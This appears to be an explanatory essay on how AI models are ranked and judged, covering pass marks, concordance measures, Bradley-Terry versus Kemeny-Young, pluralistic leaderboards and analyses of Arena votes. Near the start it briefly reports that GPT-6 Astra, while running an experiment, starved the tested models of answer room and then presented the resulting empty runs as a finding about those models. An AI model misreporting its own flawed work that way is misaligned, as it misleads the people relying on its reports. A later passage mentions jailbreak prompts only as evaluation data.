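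Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the fixed standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which rank highest on Epoch's capabilities index.

Epoch builds this index from benchmark results, not votes. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports separate versions of the index for math and software engineering. The lack of a pass mark is therefore a problem for relative scales in general, whether they are based on votes or benchmarks.

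An earlier round of the same project used a fixed standard, which can show whether even the best output is good enough. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded outputs against the criteria they would apply to a human employee, with 100% meaning that Epoch could hand the task over. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it then reported these failures as a finding about the models. Epoch would have sent this report back, even though it might well have beaten a weaker model's.

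Fable 5.1 usually made acceptable basic charts on the first try. Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. A pairwise ranking wouldn't have shown when a model became good enough at this task. But Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria first.

### Anchoring the scale

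One way to give a relative scale some fixed points is to tie it to judgments that already have an agreed meaning. Sachdeva and Boudol tried this with language models that rate hate speech. They used a collection of 50,070 comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. Their Rasch model separates four influences on each rating:

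$$\text{log-odds of the higher rating} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau$$

where $\theta$ is the hatefulness of the comment, $\delta$ the difficulty of the question, $\alpha$ the severity of the rater and $\tau$ the threshold between two neighbouring ratings. The log-odds compare each rating with the one just below it. A more severe rater, in this terminology, needs more evidence before calling something hateful.

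The researchers anchored the scale by fixing the comments and questions at the values they had estimated from human ratings, then estimated each language model's severity on it. More capable models tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52 across 33 models.

They also built a separate scale from the ratings of nine language models. Its order of comments was close to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but the distances between questions differed. Respect, insult and attack had similar spacing on both scales, while dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the language models' scale. Greater consistency among the language models would not explain this alone, because it should have stretched all the gaps together. These data are ratings, not pairwise votes, but they show that two groups of judges can largely agree on an order and still disagree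 about distances.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, combined pairwise choices with ratings. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, both by comparing pairs and by giving marks from 1 to 5. The comparisons stayed within each category, so they couldn't show whether a landscape with a high score was better than a flower painting with a high score. The researchers therefore chose paintings on whose marks the experts closely agreed and used them as anchors. They pulled the comparison scores of these paintings towards their marks and converted all the scores to the 1–5 scale:

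$$\text{score} = 1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-(aq+b)}}$$

where $q$ is a painting's score from the comparisons, and $a$ and $b$ are chosen to fit the anchors.

Zhao and colleagues did this once with Elo and once with Davidson's version of Bradley-Terry. The two sets of scores differed by 0.157 on average with anchors and by 0.282 without them. Anchors therefore make the result depend less on the method, but the distances could still be wrong, because both methods used the same comparisons, anchors and final curve. The anchors also carry any unevenness in the experts' marks into the scores. If experts are much more reluctant to give a 5 than a 4, the step from 4 to 5 may be larger than the step from 3 to 4.

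A hospital could use the same idea to put a pass mark on a ranking of medical chatbots. Its doctors would label some answers as safe or unsafe to give to a patient, and include these answers in the comparisons. The hospital could then see which chatbots typically give answers above the pass mark. It would still have to count how often each chatbot's answers fall below it, because a chatbot with an excellent average score may give dangerous advice to one patient in ten.

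## How does ordering by agreement differ from ordering by score?

The distances between scores are hard to interpret, so one alternative is to use order alone. Statisticians can measure how well two rankings agree, and voting theorists use the same idea to build a ranking by looking for the order that agrees with as many votes as possible. This ranking can differ from a Bradley-Terry ranking even with three models and five voters.

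Suppose five tenants compare letters from models A, B and C. Three of them rank C first, A second and B third. The other two rank A first, B second and C third. In *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025) use these five rankings to show how the two approaches can order the same models differently.

The five rankings contain 15 pairwise judgments, three each. C beats A by 3 votes to 2 and B by 3 to 2, so C is the *Condorcet winner*, the item that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. But A wins the most judgments, with 7 to C's 6 and B's 2, because all five tenants prefer A to B.

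### Counting concordant pairs

Take one tenant from each group. Both put A above B, so their rankings are *concordant* on that pair. They are *discordant* on the other two pairs, because one tenant puts C above A and B and the other puts it below them. Kendall's tau subtracts the discordant pairs from the concordant ones and divides by the number of pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{n_{\text{con}} - n_{\text{dis}}}{n_{\text{pairs}}}$$

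Here $\tau$ is $(1-2)/3$, or about −0.33. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, opposite rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

The *concordance probability*, or C-index, gives the same information as a share of pairs. If tied pairs count half,

$$\text{C-index} = \frac{n_{\text{con}} + \tfrac{1}{2}n_{\text{tie}}}{n_{\text{pairs}}} = \frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

For the two tenants it is one third. Qin (2026), in *Validating Spectral Quality Measures as Proxies for Task Performance*, gives an example in which two orderings agree on 70 pairs, disagree on 20 and tie on 10. Tau is then 0.50 and the C-index is 0.75. (Some versions of tau adjust the denominator for ties, and the conversion is then only approximate.)

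The rule for ties matters when a judge gives coarse marks. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AHP-Powered LLM Reasoning for Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Open-Ended Responses*, used a concordance index that gives no credit for ties. When GPT-4 sorted 80 student essays about a smoking ban into four levels, its concordance with the students' known levels of English was 10.4%. GPT-4 probably gave most of the essays the same level, because without ties a score that low would mean it had put nearly every pair in the wrong order. A judge that gave every essay the same level would score zero on this index, but 50% if ties counted half.

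Kendall's W extends the idea to several judges. We add up the ranks each model receives, counting first place as 1. The five tenants give A a total of 8, C a total of 9 and B a total of 13. Then

$$W = \frac{S}{m^2(n^3-n)/12}$$

where $m$ is the number of judges, $n$ is the number of items, and $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. The denominator is the value $S$ would have if all the judges agreed. For the tenants, $W$ is 14/50, or 0.28. This suggests weak agreement throughout the group, although the tenants actually form two blocs whose members agree completely with each other.

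### The same order at a different level

Lin's concordance correlation coefficient has a confusingly similar name, but it compares the values of two sets of scores as well as their order:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(x,y)}{\text{Var}(x)+\text{Var}(y)+(\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}$$

Suppose people give three answers marks of 2, 3 and 4, and an AI judge gives them 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the answers in the same order, so Kendall's tau is 1. Lin's coefficient is only 0.57, because the judge's marks are all one point higher. Lin's coefficient also falls below 1 if the judge spreads its marks more widely or more narrowly than people do.

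Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of measure in *EvalResearchBench*. They had AI agents design short tests to stand in for 14 established benchmarks, and ran the tests on 13 models. Kimi K3's test put 74.6% of the pairs of models in the same order as the benchmarks did, compared with 64.9% for Claude Opus 5's. But Opus 5's test did better on Lin's coefficient, which measures how closely the scores themselves match, by 0.22 to 0.18. Each agent designed only one test, so this is little evidence about which agent is better at designing tests. Of these two tests, though, Kimi K3's is better for finding out which of two models is stronger, even though its scores match the benchmarks' scores less closely.

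### The order that contradicts the fewest votes

The Kemeny-Young method, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, ranks items in whichever order agrees with the most pairwise judgments. With three models there are only six possible orders:

| Order | Judgments it agrees with, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| C, A, B | 11 |
| A, C, B | 10 |
| A, B, C | 9 |
| C, B, A | 6 |
| B, C, A | 5 |
| B, A, C | 4 |

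The method always puts a Condorcet winner first. If the winner were lower, swapping it with the item just above would change the order of only that pair, and the new order would agree with more votes because a majority prefers the winner. When majority preferences form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner, the method still returns an order, or several tied ones, that overrides as few votes as possible.

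Kemeny-Young can also serve as a statistical estimate. If there is a true ranking, and each voter orders every pair correctly with the same probability, above one half, then the Kemeny-Young order is the ranking that makes the votes most probable. This assumes that people find it as easy to order two nearly equal models as to order the best and the worst, which is rarely realistic. The Bradley-Terry model allows for more mistakes on close pairs, but it assumes that the chance of a mistake falls along a particular curve as the gap between the models grows.

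### Why Bradley-Terry puts A first

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the same 15 judgments gives these predictions:

| Pair | Actual votes | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5 of 5 | 82% |
| C over B | 3 of 5 | 78% |
| A over C | 2 of 5 | 58% |

A leads C by about 53 Elo points, although most of the tenants prefer C to A. Asking a thousand more tenants wouldn't change this if they split in the same proportions.

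This is because the fitted scores always give each model as many expected wins as it actually had. If C scored above A, C would be expected to beat A more than half the time and to beat B more often than A would. Since every pair has the same number of votes, C would then have more expected wins than A. But C won 6 times and A won 7, so C can't score above A.

The same argument works for any number of models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when every pair of models has the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry ranking matches the *Borda count* ranking. The Borda count gives a model one point for each rival a voter places below it, so the Borda totals here are also 7, 6 and 2.

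If we remove B, the Bradley-Terry order of A and C reverses. C's 3–2 win over A is the only result left, so C comes first with a predicted win rate of 60%, even though no tenant has changed her mind about either model. The order also reverses if B stays and the two tenants who ranked A, B, C switch to B, A, C. A then has only 5 wins, which puts it below C, although every tenant still ranks A and C in the same order as before.

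Whether A or C deserves first place depends on the purpose of the ranking. B might be an old version of A that nobody uses any more. A's five wins over B would then be irrelevant to a landlord-letter service choosing between A and C, and the service should choose C if it wants to please the majority. But two of the five tenants rank C last, and nobody ranks A last. A may be the better compromise if tenants would be much less satisfied with a system they rank lower, but we can't determine that from rankings alone.

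Voting theory also gives an argument for the Borda count. If two separate groups of voters each choose the same winner, it seems reasonable that the combined group should too. The Borda count has this property, but *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* points out that no deterministic voting rule can have it and also always elect the Condorcet winner. *Maximal lotteries* has both properties, because it returns a probability for each candidate instead of a single winner. For the five tenants, it would choose C with certainty.

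### What changes when some pairs meet more often

Suppose the win rates stay the same, but A and C meet 10 times instead of 5, so C wins 6 and A wins 4. Each now has 9 wins from 15 battles, 10 against each other and 5 against B, so Bradley-Terry rates them equally. If they meet more than 10 times, C ranks first. Their Bradley-Terry order therefore depends on how the operator schedules the battles. The Kemeny-Young order stays C, A, B, because the same model still wins most of the battles in each pair.

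We can make the Borda count independent of the schedule by averaging win rates instead of adding up wins. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) estimates each win rate as

$$\tilde{p}_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}+\tfrac12}{n_{ij}+1}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$ and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times they met. The added half prevents estimates of exactly 0% or 100%. A model's score is its average estimated win rate over all its rivals. With five votes per pair, that gives A 67%, C 58% and B 25%. A stays ahead of C however often the two of them meet.

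The Kemeny-Young method works poorly when many pairs have never been compared, as on Arena, because it counts a pair without votes as an even split. Fang and colleagues note that methods based on counting wins make no use of indirect comparisons. Suppose A beats B in 90% of votes and C beats B in 60%, but A and C have never been compared. Bradley-Terry puts A above C. Kemeny-Young can't rank either above the other, because the orders A, C, B and C, A, B differ only on A and C, and so agree with the same votes.

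If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and we know every pair's win rate, its order matches the Borda order, which ranks items by average win rate. However, *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) proves that a small departure from the model can be enough to make the two methods rank a pair of items in opposite orders. The departure it constructs shrinks as the number of items grows, and is about the smallest that a statistical test could reliably detect. The data could therefore pass a test of the model even though the two methods disagree about which of two items ranks higher.

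### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Kemeny-Young soon becomes too slow to compute by checking every order. Ten models have about 3.6 million possible orders, and 20 models have more than two quintillion. Lanctot and colleagues therefore developed an approximation called Soft Condorcet Optimization. It gives each item a rating, $\theta$, and looks for the ratings that minimise

$$L = \sum_{a \neq b} N(a,b)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{(\theta_a-\theta_b)/T}}$$

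where $N(a,b)$ is the number of votes for $a$ over $b$, and $T$ controls how sharply the function changes. A vote for $a$ over $b$ adds almost nothing to $L$ if $a$ is rated far above $b$, a half if they are equal, and almost 1 if $a$ is far below. When the ratings are well separated, $L$ is close to the number of votes that the ranking contradicts. For the five tenants, this is 4 for the order C, A, B and 5 for A, C, B.

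Bradley-Terry uses the same curve but minimises the negative logarithm of each vote's probability. The penalty for a single contradicted vote can therefore grow without limit, whereas in Soft Condorcet Optimization it never exceeds 1. In the example, the two votes for B over C add a large penalty if C gets a high Bradley-Terry score, but they can add no more than 2 in total under Soft Condorcet Optimization.

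Lanctot and colleagues prove that raising a Condorcet winner's rating always reduces $L$. They limit ratings to a fixed range, such as 0 to 100, so at the best solution a Condorcet winner gets the highest rating allowed. The size of its lead therefore has no meaning, and the ratings only put the items in order. A Condorcet winner is guaranteed the top rating only if the computer finds the best solution. Unlike the Bradley-Terry likelihood, $L$ can have several local minima, and a descent method may stop at one that isn't the lowest.

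To see how often that happens, the researchers ran the method on 12,680 sets of real rankings from elections, sports and other sources, grouped by the number of items ranked. Among sets with a Condorcet winner, the method put that winner first in 92–100% of cases in the groups with up to 500 items, but in only 56% of cases with more than 500. For the 865 sets with at most ten items, the researchers could also compute the exact Kemeny-Young ranking. The method's ranking differed from it most in the group of six-item sets, where the two disagreed on an average of 4.3% of pairs, or less than one of the 15 pairs.

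The next test used simulated tournaments among 20 players whose true order was known. When at least 59% of the possible pairs had never met, Soft Condorcet Optimization came closest to the true order, whether players met at random or faced opponents of similar skill. Elo scores did about as well with random opponents, but worse when opponents had similar skill, as in many online games.

Finally, the researchers ranked 52,958 people who had played the seven-player board game Diplomacy online, and used the ranking to predict the results of games they had held back. Each game has 21 pairs of players. The method got 8.10 of them wrong on average, compared with 8.34 for Elo, so it ordered about 61% of pairs correctly and Elo about 60%. This small advantage may be slightly overstated, because 8.10 is the method's lowest error on the held-back games, and the error rose again with further training.

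A variant with a different loss function did slightly better still, at 8.05, even though it puts A first in the five-voter example, as Bradley-Terry does. The Diplomacy result is therefore not evidence that putting Condorcet winners first makes a ranking more accurate.

### Margins

Kemeny-Young counts how many voters prefer A to B, but it returns the same order for the tenants whether A wins 5 to 0 or 3 to 2. A buyer who can get B at half the price would want to know the margin.

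*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in comparing a model's scores for answers with people's choices between them. The share of pairs that the model puts in the right order is simple to estimate and always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores the strength of preferences. The average score gap between the preferred and rejected answers reflects that strength, but depends on the units of the scores.

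Bradley-Terry scores provide margins, but these are reliable only if one score per model is enough to predict the win rate for each pair. For A and C, that assumption led to a predicted win rate of 58% instead of 40%. For a pair with no direct votes, such a prediction is still usually better than having no estimate.

### When one bad failure rules a model out

Researchers who study decisions with several criteria order options by agreement in a different way, treating the criteria as the "voters". Bernard Roy founded the best-known family of these methods, ELECTRE, which tests whether one option *outranks* another, meaning that it is at least as good overall. *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models* (Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot, 2021) gives two conditions for outranking. The criteria on which the first option is at least about as good must together carry enough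 weight, and the first option must not be unacceptably worse on any criterion.

Suppose a landlord-letter service marks two models out of 10 on four equally important criteria:

| | Clarity | Tone | Speed | Legal accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 9 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 7.25 |
| Model E | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7.00 |

D wins on three of the four criteria and has the higher average. Suppose the service treats differences of up to 1 point as negligible, requires agreement from 60% of the weight, and sets a veto at a 4-point deficit. D passes the concordance test with 75%, but it is 5 points behind on legal accuracy, which triggers the veto, so D doesn't outrank E. E doesn't outrank D either, because it has only 25% of the weight. The method therefore leaves the two models unranked, or *incomparable*.

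A simple version of ELECTRE applies the veto all at once, while in ELECTRE III opposition grows gradually between two thresholds. Bouyssou and colleagues give an example with three equally weighted criteria, in which opposition reaches full strength at a 4-point deficit. An option is good enough on two criteria, so its concordance is 2/3. If it is 3 points behind on the third, the opposition is too weak to lower its credibility, which stays at 2/3 and passes the 0.6 cut-off. If it is 3.5 points behind, its credibility falls to 0.5 and it fails.

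*Differentially Private Rankings via Outranking Methods and Performance Data Aggregation* (Del Vasto-Terrientes, 2025) contrasts this with PROMETHEE II, an outranking method that produces a complete ranking. PROMETHEE II has no veto and adds up the weighted preferences for and against each option. If every lead of 2 points or more counts in full, it would rank D above E, because D's strong results on clarity and tone would make up for its invented laws.

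ELECTRE's result seems more sensible for legal or medical advice, but it depends heavily on thresholds that somebody has to choose. With a veto at 6 points instead of 4, D would outrank E. Because the veto depends on the size of a difference, the marks must also show how far apart two systems are, as well as which is better. Arena's votes couldn't provide such marks, because each voter combines everything she cares about into a single choice.

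### Using concordance to check a judge

Measures of agreement can also test whether an AI judge can replace human ones. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had people and four language models rank 70 short research proposals by students on 20 questions. For each pair of proposals on the same question, they checked whether a judge's order matched the human panel's average ranking, leaving out ties. GPT-4.1 agreed with the panel on 80.5% of pairs, compared with 83.1% for individual human reviewers.

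The small gap between GPT-4.1 and the human reviewers depends on how agreement is measured. On Kendall's tau, GPT-4.1 scored 0.42 and the human reviewers 0.57. If ties counted half, these would correspond to concordance of about 71% and 79%, a much larger gap. GPT-4.1 also picked the panel's favourite proposal for only 55% of the questions, compared with 70% for the human reviewers. But the human reviewers had an advantage, because each reviewer's own ranking was part of the panel average. The figures are also imprecise, because there were only three or four proposals per question on average.

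The other three judges did worse, with concordance between 59.8% and 71.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B had the lowest concordance, although its marks were about as close to the panel's average marks as a typical human reviewer's. Its tau was 0.02, so its rankings were almost unrelated to the panel's. A judge can get close to the average marks without ranking proposals well if it gives every proposal a mark near the middle. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 gave higher marks to proposals written with AI help, while the human panel's average marks were the same with or without it. A judge with high overall concordance can therefore still have a bias that seriously distorts a particular comparison.

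Figures from different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different human benchmarks. *AVENUE* (2026), a test of AI systems that edit video and sound, found 67.0% agreement between its main AI judge and individual people, and 71.1% between one person and another. These figures are lower than Chen and colleagues' partly because an individual is a noisier standard than a panel's average. On a leave-one-out measure, which avoids comparing people with themselves, agreement was 72.5% for the AI judge and 79.2% for people.

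An AI judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other without being a good judge. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), people and language models ranked four answers by how well they suited a described person. DeepSeek agreed with the human raters on 53.7% of pairs, while the raters agreed with each other on only 48.4%. Random choices would agree on about 50% of pairs, so the human rankings were too inconsistent to show whether DeepSeek had judged well.

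## Whose preferences does a single ranking represent?

Arena's overall ranking gives each AI model a single score, even though a tenant who wants a letter and a programmer who wants a database query may need very different things from a chatbot. In effect, the ranking treats every vote as coming from the same average person, who asks the same mix of questions as Arena's visitors. This does little harm if people mostly agree about which models are better, but if they don't, the top models may suit some people badly, and the votes may not show this.

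### Two populations with the same votes

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, describe two imaginary populations that use six models, A to F.

| Population | Rankings, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Divided | 60%: ABCDEF; 40%: FEDCBA |
| Diverse | 10% each: ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB |

The first population consists of two opposed camps, while the second has ten small groups that all disagree with each other. Yet in both populations, for every pair of models, 60% of people prefer the one with the earlier letter. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore ranks the models from A to F in both cases.

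These votes break the product rule, which would require A to beat C 69% of the time instead of 60%. A statistician could therefore see that one score per model doesn't fit, but not why, because both populations break the rule in exactly the same way. Neither more votes nor a better analysis would reveal the reason if the analysis used only the win rates for each pair.

A second vote from the same person would help distinguish the two populations. Everyone who prefers A to B in the divided population also prefers B to C, while only half of them do in the diverse one. A platform loses this information when it pools votes without linking the ones from the same person.

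The difference matters to anyone who tries the top three models and keeps her favourite. Everyone's favourite in the diverse population is A, B or C, but in the divided population those are the three models that 40% of people like least.

### A shortlist with something for everyone

Haghtalab and colleagues address this problem with a condition called *local stability*, borrowed from research on electing committees. A list of $k$ models is locally stable unless more than $1/k$ of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the divided population, the list A, B, C fails because 40% of people prefer F to all three, which is above the limit of one third. A ranking is locally stable if its top $k$ models are locally stable for every $k$. Moving F up to second place would achieve this, since everyone's favourite would then be in the top two.

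F would rank second even though 60% of people like it least. A ranking of this kind lists models worth trying and does not order them by general quality. Local stability also doesn't help to choose the top model, because when $k$ is 1 the limit is 100% and any model passes.

The proposed method builds a list of models in rounds. Each round adds a few models that suit many of the remaining users, then sets aside the users who are now well served. Identifying those users takes several votes from each person, and the number of votes per person grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list. In one simulated run with 20 models, the method used about 39,000 users, who made a median of 24 comparisons each. A simpler version, which adds one model at a time, used about 74,000 users, who made a median of five comparisons each. Both versions choose each person's pairs based on earlier answers,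 so Arena couldn't apply them to the votes it already has.

The mathematical guarantee is loose. For a single list, it limits the share of dissatisfied users to about $16/k$ instead of $1/k$, which is informative only when the list has more than 16 models. For a full ranking, the limit is at least four times as high. The simpler version has no guarantee, but in the simulations both versions did far better than these limits.

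Haghtalab and colleagues also ran a test based on Arena data, with simulated users because nobody on Arena ranks 20 models. They fitted a separate ranking to the votes in each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then treated each category as a group of users whose rankings vary randomly around the category's ranking. When users varied little within each group, the top four and top five of the Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability. With moderate variation only the top five did, and with large variation the whole ranking satisfied it. Both versions of the new method satisfied local stability in every case.

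The published category rankings suggest that a single model caused these failures. An early preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in two categories that made up 30% of the simulated users, above the limits of 25% for a list of four and 20% for a list of five, but the Bradley-Terry ranking put it sixth. The finished Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o took the top two places in that ranking, and one or the other came second in each of the two categories. Most users in these categories would therefore have found their second choice at the top of the list. Local stability depends only on order, so it does not distinguish these users from those left with the models they like least.

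### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the data used to fit the scores. Hidden context could be who the judge is, what she wants the answer for, or which instructions she followed.

One paper gives the example of a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the company pools all its customers' choices and trains on them, the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This makes the advice slightly better for most users, but a few may never learn how they could afford college.

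Even with hidden context, a single score fitted to evenly spread votes ranks options by Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if people's values vary around the average in the same way for every option, and independently from one option to the next. Ordinary differences in taste may roughly meet these conditions, but advice about the Pell Grant doesn't, because its value varies much more between students than the value of most other advice.

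The researchers also studied hidden context in real data. Anthropic had asked raters to choose the more helpful of two answers in one set of comparisons and the less harmful in another. The researchers trained one reward model on each set and a third on both. They tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
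|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both sets was not given the instruction behind each choice, so it learned a compromise between the two instructions. It still ranked the harmful answer higher for a quarter of the jailbreaks.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models to estimate a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, which is a sign of hidden context. When another version judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the share of jailbreaks on which it preferred the harmful answer fell to 13.4%, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

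Pooled choices can therefore show that people disagree about some answers more than others, but not whether they fall into camps. This method uses only the results for each pair, so it would give the same output for the divided population as for the diverse one.

### What Arena's visitors ask

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts were about programming or AI, which suggests that software developers have a large influence on the ranking. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons. In another 205 prompts, users asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a popular chatbot test.

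The researchers sorted the prompts into 53 categories and compared the ranking in each with the overall ranking. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance, but only 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for data processing. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. A model from the Chinese company MiniMax was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

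Some of these differences are noise, because each category has far fewer votes than the full dataset. But chance probably does not explain MiniMax's result, since the model won 138 mathematics battles and lost 30.

### Do different people rank models differently?

Arena's public data don't identify voters, so researchers who want to compare groups of people usually have to recruit them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries rate answers from 21 models. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher among those in Africa. However, rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a great deal, so some of these shifts could be noise.

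The most popular model in PRISM's US sample had a 45% chance of giving the answer a person liked best out of four. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model will satisfy everyone, which is probably true, but the 45% doesn't prove it. Each person was comparing answers to one prompt, and someone who likes a model best overall can still prefer another model's answer to a particular question. Better evidence comes from people who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, and still preferred different answers.

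*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is a much larger study from Prolific, which recruits people for online research and so has an interest in showing that careful recruitment matters. In the study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chatted with pairs of models on topics of their choice. The researchers gave each of the 28 models one general score plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match census data.

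Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over, while in Britain it fell from second to tenth. But many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a small change in preferences could move them several places. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clear leader, with a 95.6% probability of being the best-liked model overall.

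Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue that language is a major source of disagreement on Arena. They point out that 72% of decisive votes are cancelled by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. But a 64 to 36 split on every pair would produce the same figure, whether or not there were groups with conflicting preferences.

They also fitted hundreds of rankings to votes in particular languages and on particular tasks, and looked for a small "portfolio" of these that would do better than the overall ranking. A ranking *covers* a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough chance of winning. Five rankings together covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking.

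This comparison is much too generous to the portfolio because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings fits it after the fact. Two opposite rankings with large gaps between scores would cover every vote, even if the voters had tossed coins. Some of the groups had only about 50 votes for up to 52 models, which can easily produce extreme scores. Seven of these rankings were enough to give the winner at least a 95% chance in 95% of votes, and nobody can predict votes that well. Models probably do differ in how well they write Thai or Arabic, but this test can't show how much.

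### Splitting the votes

The simplest remedy is to publish separate rankings for categories such as mathematics, creative writing or Chinese, as Arena does. These rankings are less precise because each uses fewer votes. If Arena split its votes into ten equal categories, each margin of error would be about three times as wide, so a score of 1,500±5 would become 1,500±16.

Ranking models in a narrow category requires collecting many more votes overall. Requests for help with SQL, a language for querying databases, make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, and that Arena would have to collect around a million votes in total to get them.

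"Prompt-to-Leaderboard" instead trains a language model to read a prompt and predict a Bradley-Terry score for every AI model on that prompt. The method doesn't need thousands of votes on SQL to rank models on it, because it can also learn from votes on similar prompts. Averaging its predictions over 100 to 250 prompts was enough to come close to the ranking for a whole category.

Frick and colleagues trained the system on up to 1.5 million Arena votes and tested it on 41,507 others. The ordinary ranking predicted these votes better than chance, and the new system improved on the ordinary ranking by several times that margin. They also built a router, which sends each prompt to the model that the system predicts will do best. In January 2025, the best of four versions of the router scored 1,389 on Arena, 25 points above the best single model available to it.

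These results are strong evidence that the best model depends on the prompt in predictable ways. But the system ranks models using only the prompt, so two people who ask the same question get the same ranking, even if one wants a short answer and the other a thorough one. A ranking based on someone's past prompts would have the same limitation, since it would reflect the topics she asks about without accounting for which answers she prefers.

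Jung and colleagues let users make the choice themselves. Their interface shows the categories of prompt in Arena's data and recalculates the ranking as the user selects categories and changes their weights. A company that makes a tutoring app could drop the software prompts and give more weight to school subjects. Ten people with experience of AI tried the interface, which is too few to show whether it leads to better choices. A user who selects only a few narrow topics will still get wide margins of error.

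### The case for a single ranking

A single ranking is easy to understand, and it uses every vote. For many users, the differences between groups may also be small compared with the differences between models. As a rough guide, the router's 25-point lead over the best single model means it would win about 54 votes in 100 against that model. By comparison, the leader of Arena's list in November 2026 would win about 80 votes in 100 against the model in 300th place.

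Differences on some prompts are larger than the average. When Frick and colleagues compared the router and the single models by their weakest categories, the router's lead grew to 51 points, or about 57 votes in 100. The defence is also less convincing near the top of the list, where scores are so close that a 25-point advantage on one kind of prompt could easily change the order.

A service that writes letters to landlords could therefore use the overall ranking to rule out most of the models. To choose among the top dozen, it would do better to ask tenants to compare letters about their own problems, and to record which votes came from the same tenant.

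## How easily does a ranking change?

Seven points separated the top two models on Arena's list of November 22, 2026. If they had swapped places a week later without either model changing, the cause could have been sampling error, which the confidence intervals beside the scores cover. But a handful of unusual votes could also have reversed the order, or Arena could have added or retired other models or changed how often it showed them. Confidence intervals don't measure how much the order depends on particular votes or on the other models.

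### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for very small sets of votes whose removal would change the top of a ranking. They couldn't try every set, because the 57,477 Arena votes in their main dataset contain about 1.7 billion pairs of votes alone. Instead, they estimated each vote's influence from a single Bradley-Terry fit. Removing a vote changes the gap between models A and B by approximately

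$$-(y-p)\,c^{\top}H^{-1}x$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the first model in the vote won and 0 if it lost, and $p$ is its fitted win probability. The vector $x$ marks the two models in the vote, $c$ marks A and B, and the matrix $H$ measures how much information all the votes provide about the scores. A vote therefore has the most influence when its result is surprising and few other votes involve the same models.

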